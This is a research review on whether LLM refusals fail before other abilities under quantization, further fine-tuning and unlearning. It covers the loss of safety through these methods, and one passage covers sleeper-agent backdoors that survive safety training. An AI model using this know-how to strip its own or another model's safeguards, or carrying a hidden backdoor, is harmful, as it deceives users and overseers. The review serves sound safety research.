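### Losing what fine-tuning added

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, measured safety before post-training by including pretrained models in their comparison with fine-tuned and quantized versions. They tested several models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. For the quantized versions, they rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits.

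Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 50.3% to 62.6%. Quantization with the best existing method tested lowered it to 57.5%, so the model kept 59% of the gain. Qwen2-7B kept 61% of its gain and Llama 2 7B kept 85%. Recency alone doesn't explain these losses, because Llama 3.1 kept more of its late gain in safety than of its late gain in general knowledge. Its MMLU score also rose during fine-tuning, from 63.9% to 68.3%, but the same quantization lowered it to 62.8%, erasing the whole gain.

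A gain from late training can disappear even if quantization doesn't damage what was learned late more than the rest. MMLU fell by about 5.5 points, which is 13% of the fine-tuned model's score above guessing. A uniform 13% loss across the model's knowledge would be enough to erase the 4.4-point gain.

SafetyBench also measures knowledge about safety more than willingness to refuse. Kharinaev and colleagues found that Llama and the version modified not to refuse both averaged 73.9% on it.

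### Fluent models that stop refusing

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) measured refusals in 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of these versions, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of the text stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B, quantized with GPTQ.

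The quality score measured how similar the model's text was to a reference text, so a model could lose knowledge or reasoning and still score well. The small Llama model's score rose by 8 points under GPTQ, although compression is unlikely to have made it more capable. These results are good evidence that fluent text doesn't guarantee intact refusals, but weak evidence that refusals broke before other abilities. Comparing refusals with mathematics might have given a different result, because under GPTQ, von Rad and colleagues' larger Llama model kept its whole MMLU score but lost a third of its score on hard mathematics.

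The compression method made a large difference. Seven of the ten versions used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. In GGUF, a family of formats often used to run models on personal computers, refusals changed by less than 3 points at every precision from 8 down to 4 bits, according to an AI judge. Each model's order of learning was the same whichever method Kadadekar used, so it can't explain the difference. Wang and Bagci were also using GPTQ when they found that the order of loss varied from model to model.

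Kadadekar counted refusals with the AI judge and with a rule that looks for typical refusal phrases, and the two counts differed by as much as 65 points for one model. But refusals also dropped by over 50 points under AWQ and GPTQ when counted with the judge, so the largest losses were not just caused by the rule.

### Quantizing stored activations

While a language model processes text, it stores some activations from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, called the KV cache, takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantized the cache in 11 models and left the weights untouched. The models therefore kept everything they had learned, and the damage affected only their use of it.

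The researchers measured the share of originally refused requests that a model answered after quantization. They compared this with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

- **Qwen 2.5 7B** began to collapse at 6 bits, and at 4 bits it answered 90% of the requests it had refused. At 6 bits its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold, and its pass rate on an instruction-following test had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.
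- **Mistral 7B** lost 15% of its refusals at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.
- **Llama 3.1 8B** lost fewer than 2% of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity rose considerably.
- **Gemma 2 9B** lost under 1% at 3 bits and 92% at 2 bits, when its perplexity also collapsed.

Only in Mistral did safety behaviours clearly fail before other abilities. In Llama, other abilities failed first, and in Qwen and Gemma everything failed together. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of other abilities, though, because a model can predict ordinary text well and still lose harder abilities.

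Xu and colleagues attribute much of the variation to coarse rounding, which can happen when a few very large values increase the step size for all the others. This harms refusals if they depend on small differences among those other values. Giving each small group of values its own step size cut Gemma's loss of refusals at 2 bits from 92% to 3%. That barely helped Qwen at 4 bits, but keeping two of its layers at full precision cut its loss from 90% to 2%.

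Counting lost refusals can also miss new refusals of safe requests. When quantized to 2 bits, Yi-1.5 9B answered 55% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused in one test, and its refusals of *safe* requests rose from 2% to 85%. Since it still refused often, it seems to have lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

### Compression that leaves refusals intact

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 report by Hong and colleagues that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. Prosvirnin and colleagues' own results were consistent with this when they gave four ordinary models 313 harmful requests before and after 4-bit quantization. Refusals rose from 95.8% to 96.2% in Gemma 2 9B, and by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points in three sizes of Qwen3. The largest increase is about 11 requests, so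 it may be chance, but refusals did not collapse. The study did not report general ability, which could have fallen further than safety.

Other studies have found that mild compression can make models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues in which moderate quantization sometimes improved this resistance, while heavier quantization could make models more vulnerable. Also in 2024, Adib Hasan and colleagues reported that moderate pruning with Wanda improved resistance while preserving performance on standard tests. One possible reason is that many jailbreaks rely on elaborate instructions, and a slightly damaged model may lose some of its ability to follow them before it loses its ability to refuse.

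Prosvirnin and colleagues also quantized a version of Qwen3-4B that somebody had modified to stop refusing requests. Its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 90.4% to 87.5%. An internal measure of how well it distinguished dangerous requests from safe ones rose from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers suggest that quantization partly erased the modification. The modification was the most recent change to the model and had made it less safe, so undoing it would make the model safer.

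### How rounding can undo late training

Unlearning provides much stronger evidence that quantization can undo a recent change. Zhang and colleagues found that retained knowledge in unlearned models rose from 21% to 83% at 4 bits. This was not simply a general improvement on the test, because quantization raised an unlearned model's score for reproducing the targeted news articles word for word from 0 to 25.0, but lowered the score of a model that had never trained on them from 20.8 to 18.5.

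The explanation lies in the size of the rounding steps. In a simple quantizer,

step = largest weight / 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.2, the step is 0.2/8 = 0.025 at 4 bits and 0.2/128 ≈ 0.0016 at 8 bits. The quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of the step.

Suppose that late training raises a weight by 0.001, from 0.030 to 0.031. At 4 bits both values round to 0.025, so the change disappears. If the weight instead rises from 0.037 to 0.038, it crosses the boundary at 0.0375, and its rounded value jumps from 0.025 to 0.050. When weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, the share whose rounded value changes is

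share = change / step

The late training changes the quantized value of 0.001/0.025 = 4% of weights at 4 bits and about 64% at 8 bits. Most weights in the 4-bit model are therefore the same as they would have been without it.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this calculation. At 8 bits, the unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision. With one ordinary unlearning method, the score for reproducing the Harry Potter novels word for word rose from 24 to 76 after 4-bit quantization. When the researchers made larger changes to selected parts of the model during unlearning, the score went from 16.6 to 16.4, although the model lost more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Unlearning came last in every case, so the size of the changes and of the rounding steps must account for the difference.

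### When small changes survive

The 4% of weights that do change move by 0.025, 25 times the intended amount, so the average change across all the weights is still 0.001. The calculation therefore doesn't mean that 4-bit quantization removes 96% of what a model learned late.

Whether a behaviour survives depends partly on how many weights contribute to it. If their changes add up with equal importance, and k of them change after rounding, the total is typically wrong by a fraction of about

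1 / √k

Suppose a behaviour depends on 10,000 weights that each rose by 0.001. After 4-bit rounding, about 400 of them would still be changed, and the total change would be accurate to within about 5%. If each weight rose by only 0.00001, about four would still be changed, and the typical error would be 50%. Many small changes can together survive rounding, but extremely small ones are mostly lost.

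Two methods for storing fine-tuned models suggest that a coarse record of how fine-tuning changed the weights is often enough. DARE (Le Yu and colleagues, 2023) randomly discards most of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, and discarding 90% and multiplying the rest by ten often has little effect on performance. Rounding the weights is similar when it cancels most changes and exaggerates a few. BitDelta (James Liu and colleagues, 2024) stores only whether each weight rose or fell and a typical size of change for each block of weights. Its steps are scaled to the changes rather than to the much larger weights, as an ordinary quantizer's are.

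This may be why 4-bit quantization reverses unlearning more reliably than it removes refusals. If safety training makes larger changes than unlearning does, or spreads them across more weights that work together, rounding should leave more of it intact. None of these studies tested this by measuring the weight changes from ordinary safety training.

### Refusal in a small part of the weights

Boyi Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal appears to depend on a small part of a model's weights. That makes it vulnerable to damage aimed at those weights. But an ability that uses few weights isn't necessarily fragile when the damage is spread throughout the model.

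Suppose an ability depends on the sum of certain weights, and noise changes each weight by about 0.01. With 100 weights of 0.01, the sum is 1 and the typical error is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 10%. With four weights of 0.25, the sum is still 1, but the typical error is √4 × 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%. With four weights of 0.01, the error is also 0.02, but the sum is only 0.04, so the error is 50%. In this example, an ability is fragile if its weights are both few and small.

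Relying on few weights could still make it harder to predict whether a safety behaviour survives compression, since a method that happens to round those weights badly would do great harm. Kadadekar found that units associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other units under AWQ and GPTQ. But models that kept refusing showed this extra error as much as those that stopped, so it did not predict which models would fail.

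## Does further fine-tuning undo safety training first?

People who adapt a model to their own work usually fine-tune it on harmless data and don't intend to change how it handles dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that this can still weaken refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers given the worst harmfulness grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Other harmless datasets had similar effects.

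Later studies confirm the finding, but the size of the effect varies widely. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, graded answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the average grade from 1.24 to 3.42 in Qwen3 1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 in Llama 3.2 3B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

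The choice of harmless examples matters too. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different fifths of one harmless dataset. The model originally gave harmful answers to 3.2% of harmful requests. This rose to 15.1% after training on the examples that called for the largest weight changes, and to 4.9% after training on those that called for moderate changes. The first group contained many questions with very short answers, whereas the model's own answers are usually wordy.

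### Did other abilities last longer?

To test the reverse-order claim, we also need to know what else the models lost. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They either changed all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows how much of each original score remained. Scores on MMLU and ARC-Easy, a test of simple science, are corrected for guessing at 25%. In the safety column, zero means the model answered every harmful request harmfully.

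| Model and training | Harmful answers | Safety kept | MMLU kept | ARC-Easy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75% | 26% | 69% | 79% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71% | 31% | 7% | 53% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2% | 104% | 99% | 103% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 45% | 59% | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
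| All weights, 100 examples | 64% | 39% | 91% | 87% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 58% | 45% | 52% | 73% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 5% | 103% | 100% | 104% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9% | 98% | 95% | 96% |

Safety clearly failed first in both models after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, and in Llama after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000. This is stronger evidence than most of the compression results, because the gaps are large and a higher zero point for safety would only widen them. But LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples harmed neither model, and on 5,000 it hardly affected Qwen. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU score almost to chance, and whether MMLU or safety fell more in that case depends on the zero point.

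Safety could have failed first for some reason other than being recent, so Guo and colleagues also gave the models late training in knowledge, using science questions and news articles, before fine-tuning them on the same 100 harmless examples. The fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on the science questions from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. On a measure of news knowledge, Llama's score fell from 46.2 to 39.8 and Qwen's from 39.4 to 37.9. These losses were far smaller than the losses of safety.

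The late training had taught the models little in most of these cases. It had slightly lowered Llama's science score and had raised Qwen's science score and Llama's news score by no more than 2 points, so those three scores mostly reflect older knowledge. Only Qwen's news score had risen much, from 32.1 to 39.4, and Qwen kept 79% of that gain after further fine-tuning. This is one case, but it suggests that a recent lesson can survive fine-tuning that removes many refusals.

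Additional safety training didn't reliably protect the models against later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained copies of the models on either 256 or about 10,000 extra refusal examples, which brought harmful answers down to zero. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Llama gave harmful answers to 86% of requests if it had been trained on the 256 extra refusals, 60% if it had been trained on the 10,000, and 75% if it had no extra safety training. Qwen did slightly worse with either amount of extra training than with none.

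### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The paper's explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than safety training and so has a much stronger influence on the model.

Their theorem concerns three datasets: the pretraining data D1, the much smaller safety data D2, and an even smaller amount of new data D3. It measures how well a model fits each dataset by how briefly the model could encode it, since a model that predicts a text well needs fewer bits to store it. As a little new data enters, the theorem gives

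change in fit to D2 ≈ C × (|D1| / |D2|) × change in fit to D1

where |D1| and |D2| are the sizes of the datasets and C is a constant that doesn't depend on them. If there are a million pretraining texts and a thousand safety texts, the fit to the safety data should worsen roughly a thousand times as fast, ignoring C. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further.

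They tested the idea in two experiments. The first concerned what they call resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on three equal portions of data in turn and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forwards) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). Training loss, a measure of error, was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards.

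The differences were often much smaller on safety data, such as 0.273 against 0.281 for the same pair of copies. The losses also come from different sets of answers. If the later copies gave more varied answers, those answers would be harder for any model to learn, and the forward loss would be higher even without a pull towards pretraining. The experiment compares only fine-tuned copies with one another, so it doesn't test a return to the pretrained model.

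The second experiment concerned rebound, a rapid return to earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Copies with more safe training started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. The same happened when the researchers taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

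Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones rebounded more strongly. As elasticity predicts, rebound was also stronger after longer pretraining, in copies of TinyLlama saved at points between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens. However, larger and better-trained models may simply learn faster from any new examples, including the opposing ones.

### Amount or order?

Pretraining is both the first stage and by far the largest, so a return to pretrained behaviour could reflect either its age or its size. The theorem is only about size. It treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, with probabilities equal to the weighted average

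p = (|D1| × p1 + |D2| × p2 + |D3| × p3) / (|D1| + |D2| + |D3|)

where p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities of a given response in each dataset. Nothing in this formula depends on which dataset came first.

The formula ignores the order of training, so it describes safety training poorly. Suppose that pretraining contains 99,000 examples of people answering a certain kind of request, and safety training contains 1,000 refusals of it. A model that matched this mixture would refuse 1% of the time, but a real model can refuse almost every time because its latest training rewarded refusing. Adding ten more answers to the mixture would lower the matching model's refusal rate only from 1% to 0.9999%, which is far from the sudden collapse that the theorem is supposed to explain.

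The theorem also seems to have a sign error. Ji and colleagues define their measure as a constant minus the length of the encoded text, so an increase should mean a better fit, but they interpret an increase as a worse fit. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than it supports their direction.

The rebound experiment wasn't a neutral perturbation, because the researchers trained the models directly against the behaviour they had just learned. A very safe model also makes larger errors on unsafe examples at first, and larger errors usually cause larger weight changes, so its safety could decline faster even without any pull from pretraining. The models still rebounded when the researchers reversed the film-review experiment, teaching the negative style first and then the positive one, so rebound isn't specific to desirable behaviour.

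The copies trained on 10,000 safe examples lost the behaviour faster than those trained on 1,000. The spring comparison might also lead us to expect the opposite. The result doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which compares two datasets within one model, but it shows that the experiment and the theorem are only loosely connected.

Bach and colleagues provide some evidence that harmless fine-tuning pulls models back towards their pretrained behaviour. The examples that most weakened safety left the models' predictions closer to those of the pretrained model. On a measure where 0 means identical predictions, the difference from pretrained Llama was 0.51 after training on these examples and 0.68 after training on middling ones. The researchers also checked whether these examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, but found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and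 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers.

### Curved paths through the weights

Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to the shape of the path the weights follow during fine-tuning. Safety may be sensitive to only a few particular combinations of weight changes, called directions. Among billions of weights, a random change would almost certainly miss these directions, so it is puzzling that harmless training so often does damage.

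Their answer depends on three conditions. First, safety is highly sensitive to a few directions. Second, the new training initially moves the weights in other directions. Third, the best direction for the new task changes as the weights move, which bends the path towards the sensitive directions. If g is the strength of this bending and t is the amount of training, movement in the sensitive directions starts out as roughly

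movement = ½ × g × t²

like the distance covered by an accelerating car. The loss of safety grows with the square of the movement:

loss = ½ × λ × movement² = λ × g² × t⁴ / 8

where λ is the sensitivity. Doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16. If the training pushed in a sensitive direction from the start, movement would grow in proportion to t, and doubling the training would multiply the loss by only 4. Safety could therefore look stable for a while and then fail quickly. The calculation applies only to the early part of training.

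The experiments support the first condition better than the others. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They also measured how far different datasets moved the weights in those directions. This distance mostly distinguished damaging datasets from milder ones when all weights could change, but not with LoRA. The researchers did not measure the bending itself, which would have required too much computation. Damage was not inevitable in practice, since training Llama 3.2 3B on the mathematics problems with LoRA left its harmfulness grade almost unchanged.

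Guo and colleagues' measurements complicate this account. They used a form of Fisher information, as Achille and colleagues did, and found that safety training had made refusals roughly a hundred times less sensitive to small weight changes in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals in part of the last layer rose 11-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They see this rise as a cause of the collapse, but it could also be a result of it, because their measure depends on how strongly the model would have to change to produce a refusal, and that increases once the model has stopped refusing.

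The curvature account doesn't depend on when an ability was learned either. An old ability that met the same three conditions would be as fragile as a new one.

### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its reply. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained versions. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less later.

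A reply that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the forbidden help. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but to only 2.1% to 16.4% when the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore succeed by making such openings more likely, without changing much else.

A little further training may have a large effect because it changes how replies open. If the opening changes from a refusal to an offer of help, the rest of the reply is likely to help too. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful examples, the first few tokens changed most, and limiting those changes made safety more durable. Harmless data could have a similar effect, since the answers in an ordinary instruction dataset almost always start by helping.

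Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow, even when it comes late. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that teaches safety in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, models trained this way suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models with standard training. They also coped better with attacks that get past the opening words. Some of a model's understanding of harm is also deeper. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal recognition of harmful content grows clearer as a reply goes on, though this may not stop the reply.

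### Forgotten or only out of reach?

If fine-tuning mostly changes how replies begin, a model that stops refusing may still recognise dangerous requests. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed that an ability can seem to disappear while the knowledge behind it remains. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

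To find out whether the old facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This restored accuracy to about 96%, even at the end of the new training. The retraining hadn't included the facts in the test, so the model must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues also removed the refusals of Llama 2 7B Chat with a small amount of hostile fine-tuning, which lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%.

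Guo and colleagues found the same after harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. The damaged model's middle layers still produced a signal for refusing, but a signal for complying outweighed it. Copying the last layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing.

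Quick recovery shows that the model can still tell which requests are dangerous, but not that its safety training has survived. Pretraining may have taught it to recognise danger, as the effect of refusal phrases on the pretrained Llama model suggests. A useful control would give the same ten refusals to a model that had never had safety training. If that model learned to refuse equally well, the quick recovery would be weak evidence that the damaged model had kept any of its safety training.

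*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test of whether a memory's age affects forgetting. The researchers taught a model two sets of invented facts, A and B, at the same time, then trained it on new facts whose answers resembled those of B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and later declined slowly. Recall of B was mostly unaffected at first. When the new answers resembled those of both sets, recall of both declined slowly, without a collapse. Since the model learned A and B at the same time, only the content of the new data can explain why it retained them differently.

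Palit and colleagues worked out the reason in a simpler network. Its internal representations of different facts have something in common, so training on new facts also moves the old ones. Early on, each old representation shifts at a rate of

shift = α × average correction for the new facts

where α is the proportion that the representations share. If the new answers all lie in the same region of the vocabulary, the corrections all point towards that region and add up. The shift hides facts whose answers lie elsewhere, but leaves the differences between them largely intact. If the new answers are spread across the vocabulary, the corrections mostly cancel out.

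The recovery happens because the network rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Subtracting the shift in a larger model removed the collapse.

Something similar might happen to refusals. Most harmless instruction data call for a helpful answer, so the corrections may push the model towards complying with every request, including dangerous ones. Refusals would then correspond to set A, and most other abilities to set B. This is only an analogy, because Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than refusals, but it would explain why safety can fail first even if it doesn't matter when the model learned it.

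### Late behaviours that persist

Some behaviours learned late are hard to remove. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain behaviours only in response to a particular cue, and these behaviours survived later safety training. They were most persistent in the largest models, whereas Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost a recently taught behaviour faster.

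This difference may be due to the kind of later training. Ji and colleagues trained directly against the behaviour. Training that never includes the cue for a hidden behaviour neither reinforces nor corrects that behaviour. The behaviour is then similar to the rare images that Maini and colleagues' networks were slow to forget.

Newer evidence suggests that this persistence is less dependable than it first seemed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models, in which whether the planted behaviour survived depended partly on the training algorithm used to plant it. The paper also predicts that teaching Anthropic's original models to talk like pirates would have removed their hidden behaviour, even though the two are unrelated.

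## Does it help to teach a behaviour earlier?

If refusals are fragile because models learn them late, developers could start teaching them during pretraining. Several research groups have tried this since 2025, and a few have varied when the teaching starts. Their experiments test the effect of timing more directly than comparing the abilities of one finished model does.

### Safety lessons in pretraining

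Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on altered web text. They used a language model to rewrite harmful passages so that the new versions explained the dangers. They turned the worst passages into dialogues that end in a refusal and articles about why the behaviour is wrong. They also scattered a special marker through harmful text as a warning.

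All the models then went through much the same safety training, and afterwards they answered hardly any harmful requests. Differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
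| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with refusals, moral articles and the marker | about 8% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the model less safe than ordinary pretraining did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on such text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

These results show that safety data in pretraining can protect refusals, but most of the comparisons change what the models learned, not when they learned it. The exception is the marker, which the researchers introduced to one model only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining. That model answered about 30% of harmful requests, but it had not been trained on the rewritten text, refusals or articles either. Compared with similar models without the marker, adding it late lowered the rate by about 9 points, from 38.8%,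 and adding it early lowered the rate by about 12 points, from 20.0%. The early marker looks more effective, especially in proportion, but it also appeared in far more of that model's training text.

### Changing the starting point

Sam and colleagues used the same kinds of safety data to study timing. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. The safety data joined the mixture at the beginning, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or not at all. Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included some refusals, followed by one pass through GSM8K.

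The researchers generated answers in two ways. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the harm marker. The table shows which starting points gave the safest models.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
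| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The effect of timing was clearest after the models were trained on mathematics. Introducing safety data early seems to help SafeBeam because the model has longer to learn to connect the marker with harmful content. When the data included markers, a simple classifier reading the model's last layer also separated safe from harmful text best if the safety data was included from the start. Starting earlier made models refuse slightly more harmless requests with SafeBeam, but not with ordinary decoding.

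If the reverse-order claim is right, the earliest lessons should last longest. That didn't quite hold under ordinary decoding, where the model that started safety training at 20% was safer after the mathematics training than the one that started at 0%. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from training on general text before it sees safety data.

Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, which Sam and colleagues list as a limitation. If the mixture stays the same after safety data is added, a model that starts at 0% trains on 600 billion tokens of that mixture, one that starts at 20% on 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% on 240 billion. The amount alone can't explain their results with ordinary decoding, because the model with the most safety data wasn't the safest. But extra data could help while a very early start does some harm, and the two effects together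 could favour a start at 20%.

It is also unclear how reliable the difference between 0% and 20% is. The researchers repeated the ordinary decoding with five random seeds, which measures how much a model's answers vary but not how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining.

Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so no two models received the same amount at different stages. A better comparison would give one model 240 billion tokens of the mixture at the start and another the same amount at the end. The early model might forget some of it before the test, however. In Ellis and Lambon Ralph's simulations, early patterns kept their advantage only because training on them continued.

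### The same lessons, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared earlier and later teaching using equal amounts of data. They wrote a constitution, a set of values for an AI assistant, and had a language model add first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging each document by the constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens. One model trained on them throughout a 500-billion-token run, and another trained on the same comments only in the last stage of pretraining. Both models had 3 billion weights and identical post-training.

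The early comments had a much larger effect on the models' values. In moral dilemmas unlike any in training, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model. The late model did no better than one that had never seen the comments. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one, and Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure may have strengthened its refusals.

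They then fine-tuned the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them followed the constitution less well and did worse on the dilemmas, but the early model kept its lead. The early comments did not clearly protect refusals, however. On one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% in every model.

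A model that keeps its lead doesn't necessarily decline more slowly. If one model's score falls from 80 to 70 and another's falls from 65 to 55, the first is still ahead, but both have lost 10 points. The early model's values may have been better after the chemistry mainly because they were better before it.

The learning rate falls in the last stage of pretraining, so the late comments may have changed the weights less than the early ones did. That could explain a weaker effect on values, although it makes the late model's resistance to jailbreaks more surprising.

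The advantage of early teaching on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared when post-training used answers written in the same style as the comments, but largely disappeared with ordinary answers to the same prompts. The model may still have had the values from pretraining, but without post-training in that style it didn't apply them as an assistant.

These refusal results look worse than those of Maini and colleagues, whose models stayed fairly safe after training on mathematics. One likely reason is that they put refusals into pretraining, whereas the comments mostly expressed values. If so, Minder and colleagues in effect tested whether values taught early protect refusals taught later, and found that they don't. The later training also differed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough.

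### Why an early start might help

When Feng and colleagues kept the amount of music text fixed, models did best on music after the chemistry training if they had seen some of the text during pretraining and some after pretraining. Saving some specialist data for later therefore seems better for retention, although *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) advises developers to add it as early in training as possible.

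Feng and colleagues explain this with a linear network like those Saxe and colleagues studied. Some patterns in music text also occur in other text, and some occur only in music. In such a network, how fast a pattern grows depends on its current strength, so a pattern that starts at exactly zero can't grow.

Suppose pretraining contains no music. The network then has no music-only patterns, and a later music stage can't create them. The network can improve at music only by adjusting patterns that music shares with other text. Chemistry training after the music stage adjusts the same patterns again and undoes some of the improvement. If pretraining does contain music, the network can learn music-only patterns, and chemistry training doesn't change them because chemistry text never activates them.

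A small amount can be enough. In pretraining, a music-only pattern has an effective strength of about

share of music × strength in music text

Music makes up 300 million of the 9 billion tokens, or about 3%. A pattern with a strength of 5 in music text therefore has an effective strength of about 0.17.

This effect comes from the order of training, unlike the greater fragility of weak patterns. But it depends on the missing patterns starting at exactly zero. Weights in a real network rarely start at exactly zero, so late training might still build new patterns if it lasts long enough.

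The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure helped in all four combinations of data the researchers tried. In models with 1 billion weights, it made no noticeable difference to how well they retained one older set of instructions for a given level of performance on the new task, but it did help with a newer, more varied set.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose training they couldn't change. They compared instruction examples that the model predicted equally well after instruction tuning. After further training on chemistry, the model forgot the examples that were already familiar to the pretrained model about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. Familiar examples may simply be easier, so this is weaker evidence about timing than the experiments that changed when the model was taught.

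### Durable lessons that come late

A behaviour may not need to be taught early to be durable. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a way to transfer the robustness of Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model to an ordinary one. SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already finished pretraining, was trained to imitate the safer model, and both then received the same safety post-training. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the imitator was safer than an ordinary model that had received only the post-training. It was also more useful than the model it had imitated.

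The imitator became robust after ordinary pretraining, so robustness must depend on what a model learns or how it learns it, as well as when. But the imitator also received extra safety training, and the amount may explain part of the result.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for safety lessons given between pretraining and post-training. Models that had these lessons stayed safe when later fine-tuning contained less safety data, while models without them became less safe. Here too, the lessons came after most of the general training.

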